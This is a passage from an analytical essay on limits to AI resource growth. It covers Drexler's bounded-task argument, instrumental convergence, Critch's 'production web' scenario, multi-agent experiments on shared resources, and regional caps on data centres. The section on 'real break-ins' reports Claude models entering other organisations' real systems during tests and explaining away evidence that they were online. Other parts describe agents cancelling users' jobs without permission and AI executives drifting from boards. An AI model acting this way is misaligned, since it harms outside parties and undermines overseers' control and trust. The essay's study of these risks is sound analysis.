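Efficiency gains also have a physical limit, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. On the rough assumption that a typical calculation erases 1,000 bits, an H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. If efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, its historical rate, chips would reach the limit in about 28 years. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go further, but nobody has built a practical one.

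At this minimum energy per calculation, 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs could still power about 30 billion times as much computing as today's AI chips provide. If compute grew 2.5-fold every year, as recent chip sales have, it would reach that limit in less than 30 years. Restrepo mentions an estimate that compute could one day reach 10^54 calculations a second, which at the same minimum would take the entire output of about 7 billion suns.

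Income could keep rising after energy use stopped growing, but only if people kept finding more valuable things to do with the same energy. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the laws of nature may limit growth more than a lack of intelligence does, because energy is essential and power stations are hard to improve.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to escape the limits on land, grid connections and cooling water by putting data centres in space. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. It expects a solar panel in the right orbit to produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. In the same month, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100. SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. These are mostly plans and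 small experiments, and no company has put anything close to a gigawatt of computing into orbit.

Cost is one obstacle to putting data centres in space. Google estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before running a data centre in space cost about as much as powering one on Earth. Prices may fall that far by the mid-2030s.

Satellites also have to radiate away their heat, because space has no air or water to carry it off. A flat radiator at 60°C that faces empty space on both sides sheds about 1,250 watts per square metre. A gigawatt of computing would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator and about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. Supplying the 1,000 terawatt-hours that data centres may use in 2030 would take about 340 square kilometres of panels.

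Orbital data centres could use sunlight that never reaches Earth and would keep most of their heat out of the atmosphere, though companies would still have to mine the materials, build the satellites and launch them from Earth. But if electricity use kept growing by 16 per cent a year, it would outgrow even a tenfold increase in the available energy in less than 16 years.

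## Whether limits on each task limit the system

In the growth models, chips and power stations multiply because people and companies invest in them, so no AI system has to seek resources for itself. Alignment theorists have usually feared a different kind of growth, in which one system gathers resources for its own goal. Drexler thought that systems doing bounded tasks would have no reason to gather resources this way, and that even an economy that tended to gather resources would not be a dangerous agent.

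### Drexler's argument

Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence covers five aims that would each help an agent achieve many different final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goal could therefore still predict that it would pursue these aims, and might have to compete with it for land or electricity.

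Drexler did not dispute this reasoning but thought people had forgotten a condition. Bostrom claimed only that the five aims serve a wide range of goals, and assumed that those goals concern the future. Drexler took this to mean goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that only has to translate the current sentence has no later use for extra computers.

Making the system more intelligent would not change this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is true, a highly intelligent machine can have the goal of translating one sentence, although people usually read the thesis as a warning that such a machine might have a worthless goal. Drexler wrote that pursuing longer-term aims for such a task "would offer no net benefit, and indeed, would waste resources". Developers who optimise a system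 for the task can train out the wasteful actions and even the planning behind them.

Drexler thought that practical work divides naturally into bounded tasks. The argument would matter little if important work needed open-ended goals. Building a translation service is one bounded task and translating a page with it is another, and clients want both finished without undue cost or delay. Finding out what users want, choosing a system, supplying it with machines, checking its work and upgrading it are also bounded tasks. He argued that these tasks together could provide a comprehensive range of services at any level of intelligence.

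In January 2026, Drexler revised his essay *The Resource Frame* to add an account of where drives for survival come from. Evolution kept the organisms that survived, so survival shaped everything about them. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and doesn't measure whether the model itself survives. Drexler compares trained models to domestic animals, which breeders selected for usefulness. He concedes that models learn goal-directed behaviour from human writing, and that some designs could produce dangerous agents. His examples include profit maximisation by companies or by AI systems that act like them.

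Drexler also thinks his opponents have the harder case to prove, because they have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that it can be built without becoming dangerous. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it does not show which designs companies will choose.

### Chess with every machine on Earth

Drexler himself describes an example that seems to count against his view. Around 1990 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky pointed out that an agent with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions another version, in which an agent consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers.

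Suppose the chess agent loses with probability 0.01/R when it uses R machines. With one machine it loses one game in 100, with ten machines one in 1,000, and with a million machines one in 100 million. If only the chance of winning counts, every extra machine helps a little, so the agent never has a reason to stop adding machines.

Now suppose that winning is worth v dollars and that each machine costs c dollars. The agent should then maximise

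v × (1 − 0.01/R) − c × R,

and the best number of machines is R = √(0.01 × v/c). If a win is worth $1,000 and a machine costs $1, the agent should use about three. If a win is worth $1 billion, it should use about 3,200. The limit disappears only if c is zero, which is the case for an agent that can take other people's machines without paying. The task therefore has to count the cost to everyone, including people the agent could rob.

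A deadline, by contrast, rules out plans that take too long. An agent with three minutes to choose a move gains nothing from starting a chip factory. But a deadline alone does not rule out every way of gathering resources, because the agent might take over other people's computers within seconds. Drexler's condition that tasks finish without undue cost or delay includes both limits, and the chess example works only because it has neither.

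Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a more general proof. Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent chooses actions in each region, and some actions require resources. Extra resources make more plans possible and rule none out, so the agent's best plan can never get worse. The agent may gather resources even in a region it is indifferent to, if a plan there yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

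The proof relies on scoring the agent only by the final state of the universe, so the agent loses nothing by taking a slow or resource-intensive route to it. The proof also doesn't show that the agent will always gather resources. If extra resources wouldn't make a better plan possible, the agent has no reason to seek or avoid them.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin denies that almost every goal calls for extreme resources. On his account, whether an action helps with a goal depends on the alternative. Acquiring extreme resources helps with nearly any goal if the alternative is acquiring none, but agents rarely face that choice. If they could acquire moderate resources instead, extreme ones help only if the goal needs that much. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with $1 as with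 $1 million.

A strict maximiser might still prefer the million, in case the shop had raised its prices or the owner needed persuading to open. But "right now" leaves little time to use the money. The example is convincing partly because the goal has a deadline, which is the kind of limit Drexler had in mind.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that safety depends on the goals that AI systems actually acquire, which may not be typical of goals in general. Training can also produce unintended aims. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a system to collect apples in a game while avoiding monsters. Collecting shields helped it survive, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. A trained system can keep such a habit if training never penalised it, though Drexler is right that the behaviour is wasteful.

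### Limited tasks and real break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. In each test, the model had to retrieve one piece of secret information from a target in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open.

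The tasks had a definite result and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, yet the models attacked real systems to try to finish. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". It also found that models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet. In Anthropic's experiments with the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

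During the incident, Mythos 5 also looked for money to pay for a service it needed. When it could not get any, it found a free alternative and carried on. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, because the model sought money as a means to an unrelated result. But Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, so nothing suggests that the model would have kept looking for money after finishing it.

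A defender of Drexler could say that these tasks were badly bounded. They limited the result, but the instructions did not state which systems the models could enter, and the barrier that should have kept them off the internet was missing. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the original claim harder to rely on, because a task is bounded only if somebody has specified the limits and the limits hold. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abort its task and finding that it couldn't.

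Such failures seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe as these four incidents, which involved seven runs. But the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If one task in 100 million failed this badly, a billion tasks a day would produce ten such failures a day on average. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where models are not told to attack anything and the company's products have safeguards that the tests lacked.

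### The same aims across an economy

In biology, a tropism is a plant's growth towards or away from something, such as light. Drexler used the word for tendencies that emerge across an economy from local incentives. He thought all five of Bostrom's aims would arise this way, even if no AI system had them as goals.

| Aim | What a single agent might do | How the aim arises among AI services |
|---|---|---|
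| Staying in existence | Prevent people from switching it off | Owners keep useful software and scrap the rest |
| Keeping the same goal | Resist changes to its goal | Security services guard software against tampering but let its owners upgrade it |
| Becoming more intelligent | Redesign itself | Researchers and AI tools develop better models |
| Improving technology | Invent tools for its own use | Competing companies improve hardware and software |
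| Acquiring resources | Take whatever it can use | Providers earn money from customers, or obtain it by theft or fraud |

Companies and other organisations already pursue all five aims. A chip maker wants sales, a utility wants customers and a software company wants a faster model, and together they increase the world's computing capacity without anyone having to plan it. Customers also favour some products over others, and the popular ones get more machines, even if *The Resource Frame* is right that training does not select models for survival.

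Drexler compared attributing a "superintelligent will" to this process with attributing a will to an ecosystem, which can be useful even though an ecosystem does not form plans. He also thought it circular to argue that an economy would turn itself into an agent to gather more resources, because only something that already behaved like an agent would do that.

The distinction is sound, and it matters to anyone who fears that an AI system will deceive its operators, since deception requires something that can plan. It matters much less to a grid operator, because a data centre draws the same power whether one agent planned it or a thousand customers paid for it. An economy can also get around obstacles without a central plan. If copper becomes expensive, some buyers switch to aluminium, and if one region refuses a data centre, the developer can apply in another.

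### Companies that keep one another growing

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how such a process could end in disaster. In his main story, software companies sell assistants that can manage a business better than people can. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so nearly all companies do it. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another and eventually need nothing from companies outside their group, which Critch calls the production web.

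Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production in its industry. People receive cheap goods, so courts and regulators can't easily show harm. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Production then gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines do not.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks that automate instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues whichever agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there even if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. In the production web, competition keeps the process going by rewarding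 whoever produces faster.

If Critch is right, making one company's AI safer may not help much, because a less careful competitor can take its place. He therefore proposes reducing competitive pressure as well as improving individual systems. Limits on each task would not prevent the outcome either, since every purchase, design and building job in the story could have such limits. In a faster version, automated factories build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then starts five more every day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, one factory would become more than 60 million in ten days, even though each building job would be small and short.

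These stories are invented, and they assume that companies quickly make the most efficient change. One reviewer admired the post but found this assumption unconvincing, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to the changes. Another reviewer thought that the biggest dangers still come from agents with harmful goals, and that the post draws attention away from them.

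### Whether companies that serve their owners would do this

Critics ask why a company would maximise production if its AI served its shareholders, who want to survive and to have money they can spend. An obedient AI chief executive could make the company as productive as possible, warn the board of the danger and hand over the proceeds when the owners asked for them. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. On this view, the AI systems in the story are simply misaligned, and aligning individual systems better would prevent the disaster.

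Defenders answer that alignment can slip gradually. At first the AI executive discusses its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to skip some, and later most. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Defenders also point out that small errors can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But this arithmetic applies only if each decision inherits the errors of the one before. A board that can still correct mistakes may keep them from building up. To the critics, an AI that keeps the board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment.

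The critics also doubt that serving people would put a company at a serious disadvantage. A rough check uses the earlier example economy, where a company that reinvests all its output grows by 25 per cent a year. A rival that gives people 1 per cent of its output grows by 24.7 per cent, and after a century it is only about a fifth smaller than the first company. If it gives them 10 per cent, it grows by 22 per cent and ends up less than a tenth of the first company's size. Companies could therefore serve people and still compete if this took only a small share of output. Defenders think that ignoring people could bring a much larger advantage early on, when companies are racing to automate.

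Governments could also intervene. A few countries control much of the world's economic and military power, and critics expect their leaders to stop a process that would kill them too. One defender's personal estimate was at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more societies will race each other to human extinction this century. Other participants thought such a race unlikely if AI advisers told leaders the truth.

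Another problem with obeying shareholders is that companies usually try to raise their share price, which is not the same as benefiting the people who own the shares. Suppose company A gains $10 million in value by destroying company B, which was worth $30 million. An investor who owns a tenth of each loses $2 million overall, and may also have to breathe company A's pollution.

The critics argue persuasively that AI systems that served their owners would not let those owners suffocate. They are less persuasive about growth in resource use, because obedient companies with satisfied shareholders would still build as many factories and data centres as customers would pay for.

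Research on gradual disempowerment raises a similar concern, but it does not require companies to turn against their owners. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, people lose bargaining power, even if every AI system does what its user asks. Companies that need fewer workers can then use their wealth to obtain laws that favour further automation, which weakens people's bargaining power again.

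Restrepo's growth model, in which workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, shows how people could lose economic influence. They could be richer than today and still have less say over how the economy uses land and energy. Votes and company shares do not depend on having a job, so they might preserve some of that influence, but it is hard to say how much because nobody has yet observed an economy that needs very few people.

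### Experiments with shared resources

Agents that each do a reasonable job for a different person can produce a poor result for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios with four kinds of limited resource: a budget of tokens, a clinic's appointments, a software team's release queue, and a joint order or booking. It compared one agent serving all the users with teams of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The table gives results for two models as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

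| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

On joint orders and bookings, the single agent fulfilled one user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Nearly all the teams' agents passed that request on, but the agent placing the order often did so before receiving the message.

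The token budget bears most directly on resource use. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that would take 288 million output tokens, but a budget of only 100 million. The agents had to decide which jobs mattered most, but many never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial. Trials with such interference usually scored higher.

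Similar agents can also all make the same mistake. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents a choice of roads and a travel tip. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. An economy in which millions of agents run on a few models may be less diverse than one would expect from the number of agents.

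Agents can also use too little of a resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had up to eight jobs to complete. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents completed an average of 6 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when the experimenters gave each agent a different number, but fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine the same number. The different numbers presumably helped by leading the agents to make different choices.

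All these experiments fixed the supply, so they can't show whether agents would make a system grow. They give clearer evidence of agents wasting resources than of agents trying to take more than they need. If the Opus 5 team and a single agent both used the whole token budget, the team would need about twice as many tokens as the single agent to produce work of the same value.

The experiments support Critch's view that the structure of a group matters, because changing it helped even when the models stayed the same. Adding an agent to lead the team raised scores on the token budget, and clearer instructions brought the clinic teams to 95 and 92 per cent, better than the single agents. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team lead may not be available in systems that arise on their own. In an economy, competing companies would first have to agree on a leader.

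### The two kinds of system compared

The table compares the agent that alignment theorists fear with an economy in which AI systems do only bounded tasks.

| Question | Single agent with an open-ended goal | Economy of bounded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the goal? | Its design or training, perhaps by accident | Many users and companies with different aims |
| What ends the activity? | Nothing, while extra resources still help | Each task ends, but the total can grow until demand, money or supplies run short |
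| Does it resist being stopped? | Yes, if stopping would defeat its goal | The tasks have no reason to, but companies and users may defend them |
| Does it respond to price and law? | Only if ignoring them would get in its way | Usually, though activity can move to places with weaker rules |
| Who benefits? | Possibly nobody | Mainly customers and owners, while others may bear some of the costs |

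The most useful difference between companies and an agent strong enough to take electricity may be how they respond to prices and laws. Companies have to pay for electricity, so a tax or a shortage makes them drop their least valuable tasks. The agent has no such reason to economise. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade and cooperate only while this gets them more than force would.

Companies can lobby against limits, which makes the difference in resistance less clear. A company has no planned end, and its pursuit of profit has no natural stopping point. Whatever it sells, a cap on its electricity use could reduce its profits, so it has a reason to oppose the cap. Instrumental convergence predicts this for any agent with an open-ended goal, which is why *The Resource Frame* includes profit maximisation among its exceptions. An economy can therefore contain open-ended agents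 even if none of its AI systems is one.

But lobbyists have to persuade officials, who can refuse, and companies want different things. A steelmaker that needs cheap electricity might welcome a cap on data centres. AI companies do not oppose every limit either. Anthropic says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", despite its huge commitments to buy computing capacity. A company can sincerely want a limit on the whole industry and still refuse to slow down alone. The events in Critch's story result from companies' failure to agree on such a limit.

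Lobbying is therefore a form of resistance, but it comes from groups with conflicting interests, and governments can overrule them. Dependence could be harder to overcome, and it can obstruct a government without anyone planning it. In the production web scenario, governments can't shut the companies down because people rely on them for basic needs, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones.

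### What bounded tasks achieve

If the limits hold, a system of bounded tasks has large advantages over an agent that would fight to keep running. Each task can use or damage only so much before it ends. People can stop the system by not sending the next request, so nobody has to overpower it. Developers can also test the system on thousands of similar tasks before release, which they can't do for a single plan that lasts for decades.

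They do not limit the number of tasks, and one task can lead to another without a person's involvement. Suppose that each task starts m further tasks on average. The expected total from one request is then

1 + m + m² + m³ + …,

which equals 1/(1 − m) if m is less than 1. If m is 0.5, one request leads to two tasks on average, and if m is 0.99 it leads to 100. If m is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, even if every task is tiny. Carlini's compiler project, with its loop of new sessions, had an m of 1 by design, so somebody had to stop it.

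A shared allowance can limit the total used by a chain of tasks. If a request is allowed a million tokens, and every task it sets off has to draw on that same million, the whole chain can't use more than that, however many tasks it contains. But the allowance doesn't stop the user from sending another request the next day, or a competitor from offering a larger allowance to win that user's business.

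## Limits placed on the total

Token budgets and rate limits don't stop total resource use from growing, because they don't restrict the number of requests or accounts. A cap limits the total directly, so once use reaches it, newcomers can get service only if other people use less or each request needs fewer resources.

### A region with 500 megawatts

Suppose a region limits its data centres to 500 megawatts, and demand is just high enough to keep them at that limit day and night. Over a year they use 4.38 terawatt-hours, enough for 14.6 trillion chat prompts at 0.3 watt-hours each. If better chips and models then halve both the electricity and the cost of a prompt, the same 500 megawatts can serve 29.2 trillion prompts a year.

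If the price elasticity is 1.2, this gain would backfire without a cap. Companies would halve the price, customers would send 2.3 times as many prompts, and the data centres would need about 575 megawatts. With the cap, companies can serve only twice as many prompts as before, so they need to cut the price by only 44 per cent to sell them all. About a ninth of the new price is extra profit for whoever holds the right to use the power.

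People get twice the service from the same amount of electricity, so the region saves none. Rebound is exactly 100 per cent in this example, and the cap prevents it from going higher, which would be backfire. If the elasticity were 0.5, the data centres would need only about 354 megawatts after the improvement, and the cap would have no effect until demand grew by another 41 per cent. A region that wanted to keep the saving would have to lower the cap as efficiency improved.

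### Taxes and quotas

The region could tax AI use instead. If a tax raises the price of a prompt by 25 per cent and the elasticity is 1.2, electricity use falls from 500 to about 383 megawatts. But if new users and products raise demand by 50 per cent a year, use returns to 500 megawatts in about eight months and reaches 860 after two years. To hold use level, the region would have to keep raising the tax so that the price of a prompt rose by 40 per cent a year. If the region taxed only electricity, and electricity made up a tenth of the price of a prompt, raising that price by 25 per cent would take a tax of 250 per cent, unless companies responded by using less electricity per prompt.

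A cap fixes the total and lets the price vary, while a tax does the reverse. If demand grew by 50 per cent a year and efficiency did not improve, the price under the cap would also rise by 40 per cent a year. A region that knows how much power it can supply, but not how fast demand will grow, has good reason to prefer the cap. It could auction the 500 megawatts to raise money, as a tax would.

Quotas limit the total only if they add up to a fixed amount. A quota for each user or building, like a limit on each request, still lets the total grow as the number of users or buildings grows.

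| Limit | What it fixes | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Use per request | Number of requests |
| Rate limit or user quota | Use per account | Number of accounts |
| Size limit for data centres | Power per site | Number of sites |
| Tax | Part of the price | Total use |
| Cap | Total use | Price, and service if efficiency improves |

### Projects blocked or paused in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that at least 75 US data-centre projects were delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The count comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which values the projects at approximately $130 billion and attributes the disruption to local opposition. The total includes both blocked and delayed projects, so it doesn't show how much capacity the US lost. At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, the projects would come to about 3 gigawatts, or more if the stated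 values leave out the chips. That is a lot for one quarter, but some of the projects may open later or elsewhere.

State governments have also acted to limit data centres. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on 14 July. The governor's order halts environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. It covers only certain discretionary approvals, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). State officials have until 12 February 2027 to publish a proposal for connecting large users to the grid. Data-centre requests in New York's grid queue totalled nearly 12 gigawatts in May, according to the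 law firm Linklaters (2026).

On 3 November, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centres outright, including Granville and Piqua, and four that banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. The 25-megawatt rule limits each site but not the total, so forty sites of exactly 25 megawatts could together draw a gigawatt, although building them would presumably cost more than building one large site.

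Some California cities have chosen much shorter pauses. Oakland's council approved a 45-day pause in October, and San Francisco approved a similar measure, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*.

### Grid queues in Denmark and Norway

Tom's Hardware reports that Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, received requests for 60 gigawatts of new connections, including 14 gigawatts for data centres, in a country whose peak use is about 7 gigawatts. Energinet paused new large connections. Its representative told Computer Weekly "we need the political decision", because the law did not allow Energinet to treat a hospital differently from a data centre and it wanted permission to do so.

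Parliament made that decision on 1 October, and the new rules took effect on 12 October. Mondaq's *Nye regler for elnettet vedtaget* (2026) describes four categories of applicant. Households, small businesses and critical services come first, followed by most other projects, then batteries, and finally data centres. A data centre can still connect if the grid has room after meeting higher-priority needs, including those the operator only expects. The Danish rules don't cap the total, so every data centre in the queue could connect if Denmark builds enough lines and power plants.

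Norway went further on 9 November, when its grid operator, Statnett, stopped reserving capacity for new data centres. The halt will last until 1 August 2027 at the latest, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). The government is designing licences that favour data centres for defence, health and other critical services. The Straits Times' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026) quotes the digitalisation minister, who wants to "ensure that we get the data centres we actually need".

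While it lasts, the Norwegian halt is the closest of these measures to a national cap, though a loose one. TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway* reports that connected data centres have about 0.8 gigawatts of capacity and that others have reserved 4.2 gigawatts. The halt doesn't affect either group, so capacity could still grow about sixfold.

These restrictions have different causes. Voters in Ohio chose restrictions partly because of water, noise and land use, so a new power station would not necessarily change their minds. New York and Norway chose to pause while they write rules, and may then allow a great deal of building. Denmark is short of grid capacity, and its politicians chose how to share out what is available. ServerNews' *Дания готовит план экстренного ограничения развития ЦОД* (2026) reports that Danish auditors criticised officials and the grid operator for failing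 to expand the grid, while the energy minister blamed foreign data centres.

### Rationing at busy hours

AI companies also ration use when they run short of chips. In March 2026 Anthropic reportedly cut its customers' quotas during busy hours. This kind of limit can move requests to another time without reducing the total. Suppose a company can serve a billion tokens an hour, but its customers want 1.4 billion an hour for six hours of the day and 0.7 billion for the other eighteen. That adds up to 21 billion tokens a day, which is less than the 24 billion the company can serve. If enough customers wait for quieter hours because of the quotas, the company serves all 21 billion.

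Rationing reduces use a little because some customers give up instead of waiting. But Anthropic did not want to keep use low, and later in the year it paid high prices for short-term capacity to end the shortage.

### Aiming for enough

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want governments to choose limits and keep them. They argue that companies in an economy that rewards endless growth are unlikely to build AI that serves human wellbeing. Their remedies come from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries.

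One remedy is satisficing, which means aiming for enough rather than as much as possible. O'Neill and colleagues define it as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one aim to the extreme. They take the thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut". Its inner ring marks what people need, such as health and education, and its outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can bear, for example from climate change and water use.

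One proposal for keeping resource use inside the outer ring combines caps on energy or materials with taxes. For AI, the caps could limit data centres' energy use or set "compute budgets". The taxes would be high enough that heavy uses of AI continue only if they bring proportionate benefits. According to the proposal, only the caps guarantee that use stays below a set limit.

This approach is stronger than a modest target alone, such as the 32 paperclips in Bostrom's example, because the outer ring limits resources as well as results.

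O'Neill and colleagues are less convincing when they warn that building advanced AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. Companies mostly train models to do tasks such as fixing code, and a model can do those well without pursuing economic growth. But the case for caps doesn't depend on this warning, because rebound and competition can raise the total even if every model does exactly what its user asks.

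They would also favour AI tools that people direct over agents that act for them, mainly to keep people in control. It could save a lot of electricity too, since Bahi estimates that a coding agent's task uses hundreds of times as much as a chat prompt.

### What a cap might cost

Companies can respond to a cap by building elsewhere. CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* reports that opponents said the laws would drive investment and jobs to other states. If companies build the 75 megawatts that don't fit in the example region across the border instead, the world uses as much electricity as it would have without the cap. Emissions could rise if the capacity moves from Norway, which has plenty of hydropower, to a country that burns coal. But moving gets harder as limits spread, and Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49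 US states.

Caps also favour companies that already have permission to build. The National Law Review tells investors that the November votes reduce new competition for existing data centres, which "may command stronger rents". In the example region, this advantage is the extra profit on each prompt. An auction would give that money to the public only if the region took back existing rights or let them expire. Norway has left existing reservations in place.

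An auction can also favour the rich because an advertising company might outbid a school for computing capacity even if the school's AI tutor would do more good. Denmark and Norway avoid this by ranking uses, so officials have to judge them. Danish grid companies have some discretion over what counts as critical to society, and according to Mondaq, it is still unclear whether critical status under other laws will be enough to qualify. Commercial data centres are harder to judge because the same chips may serve a hospital in the morning and a video app in the evening.

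Any cap that binds will prevent some work that people would have paid for. If price decides who gets capacity, buyers should first drop the uses they value least, such as uploading thousands of songs that almost nobody hears. But companies might also cut research, and nobody can say in advance what a cancelled experiment would have found.

### Energy saved and added in other sectors

Some of the lost work might have saved energy outside data centres. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if American offices, factories and transport firms adopted AI wherever it could affect their work. In the model, the result for each sector depends on rebound. If AI saves 20 per cent of the energy per delivery and the number of deliveries rises by 10 per cent, total energy use falls by 12 per cent. If deliveries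 rise by 40 per cent, total energy use rises by 12 per cent. A 25 per cent rise in deliveries would cancel out the saving.

The figures below are in terawatt-hours a year and cover electricity, gas and petroleum. The last column gives the range containing 90 per cent of the model's runs.

| Sector | Energy use that AI could affect | Net change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 1,230 | −64 | −147 to +23 |
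| Industry | 1,320 | +366 | +144 to +642 |
| Commercial transport | 1,000 | +328 | +117 to +592 |
| All three | 3,550 | +633 | +152 to +1,207 |

Cheaper building management doesn't increase demand for offices much, so most of the saving remains, but cheaper freight and manufacturing lead people to ship and buy more. The net increase is more than three times the 176 terawatt-hours that US data centres used in 2023.

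The split between sectors depends heavily on the model's assumptions. No estimates of rebound from AI exist for these sectors, so He and colleagues borrowed values from other research, including studies of ride-hailing and self-driving cars. They assumed that demand responds at least twice as strongly in industry and transport as in commercial buildings. Given their other values, the threshold above which a sector's energy use rises lies between those two ranges, so the model was almost bound to show savings in commercial buildings and increases in industry and transport. They acknowledge that their percentages measure robustness within the model, not real probabilities. A more cautious reading of the borrowed studies halves the total increase.

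If the model is roughly right, a cap on AI would give up some energy savings in offices but prevent larger increases in energy use in factories and freight. People would also lose goods and journeys they wanted, which the extra energy would have made possible. A cap on data centres' electricity would leave the diesel in lorries and the gas in factories uncapped. Only a wider limit, such as one on a whole country's energy use, would cover those fuels too.

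### Who could set a cap across borders

No international body has the power to cap the electricity that AI uses worldwide. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for the German Informatics Society, calls for global rules that treat AI as infrastructure with consequences for the whole planet. O'Neill and colleagues want to govern AI as a global commons, with authority shared among many overlapping bodies. Either plan would need the United States and China, because a large country that stayed out could attract the projects that others turned away.

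A cap on something broader than AI may be easier to agree on. The European Union's emissions trading system already caps carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and heavy industry across the EU and a few neighbours, including Norway. It applies whatever the electricity is used for, so regulators don't have to count AI requests. But it doesn't limit electricity use, so data centres can keep growing under it if they use clean power or if other emitters cut back.

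A cap on data centres alone would require better measurements. Schön and colleagues want independent checks to replace companies' own reports. California has made a start with seven laws signed in September. According to KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026), one sets up a registry process for data-centre operators, and another requires developers to disclose their expected water demand before a project can get local approval.

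Inspectors would need to measure energy use as well as the size of grid connections. The world's data centres use less than half the electricity their full capacity would allow, so their use could roughly double without any new connections. Inspectors would also have to count power generated on site. Norway may ask new data centres to build their own gas-fired plants, and that electricity would not appear in the grid's figures.

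The effects in other sectors are even harder to measure. He and colleagues recommend that official energy surveys include a question on whether each site uses AI, and they consider the most important thing to measure to be how demand responds to lower costs. A survey could record haulage firms' fuel use per delivery and number of deliveries before and after they adopt AI.
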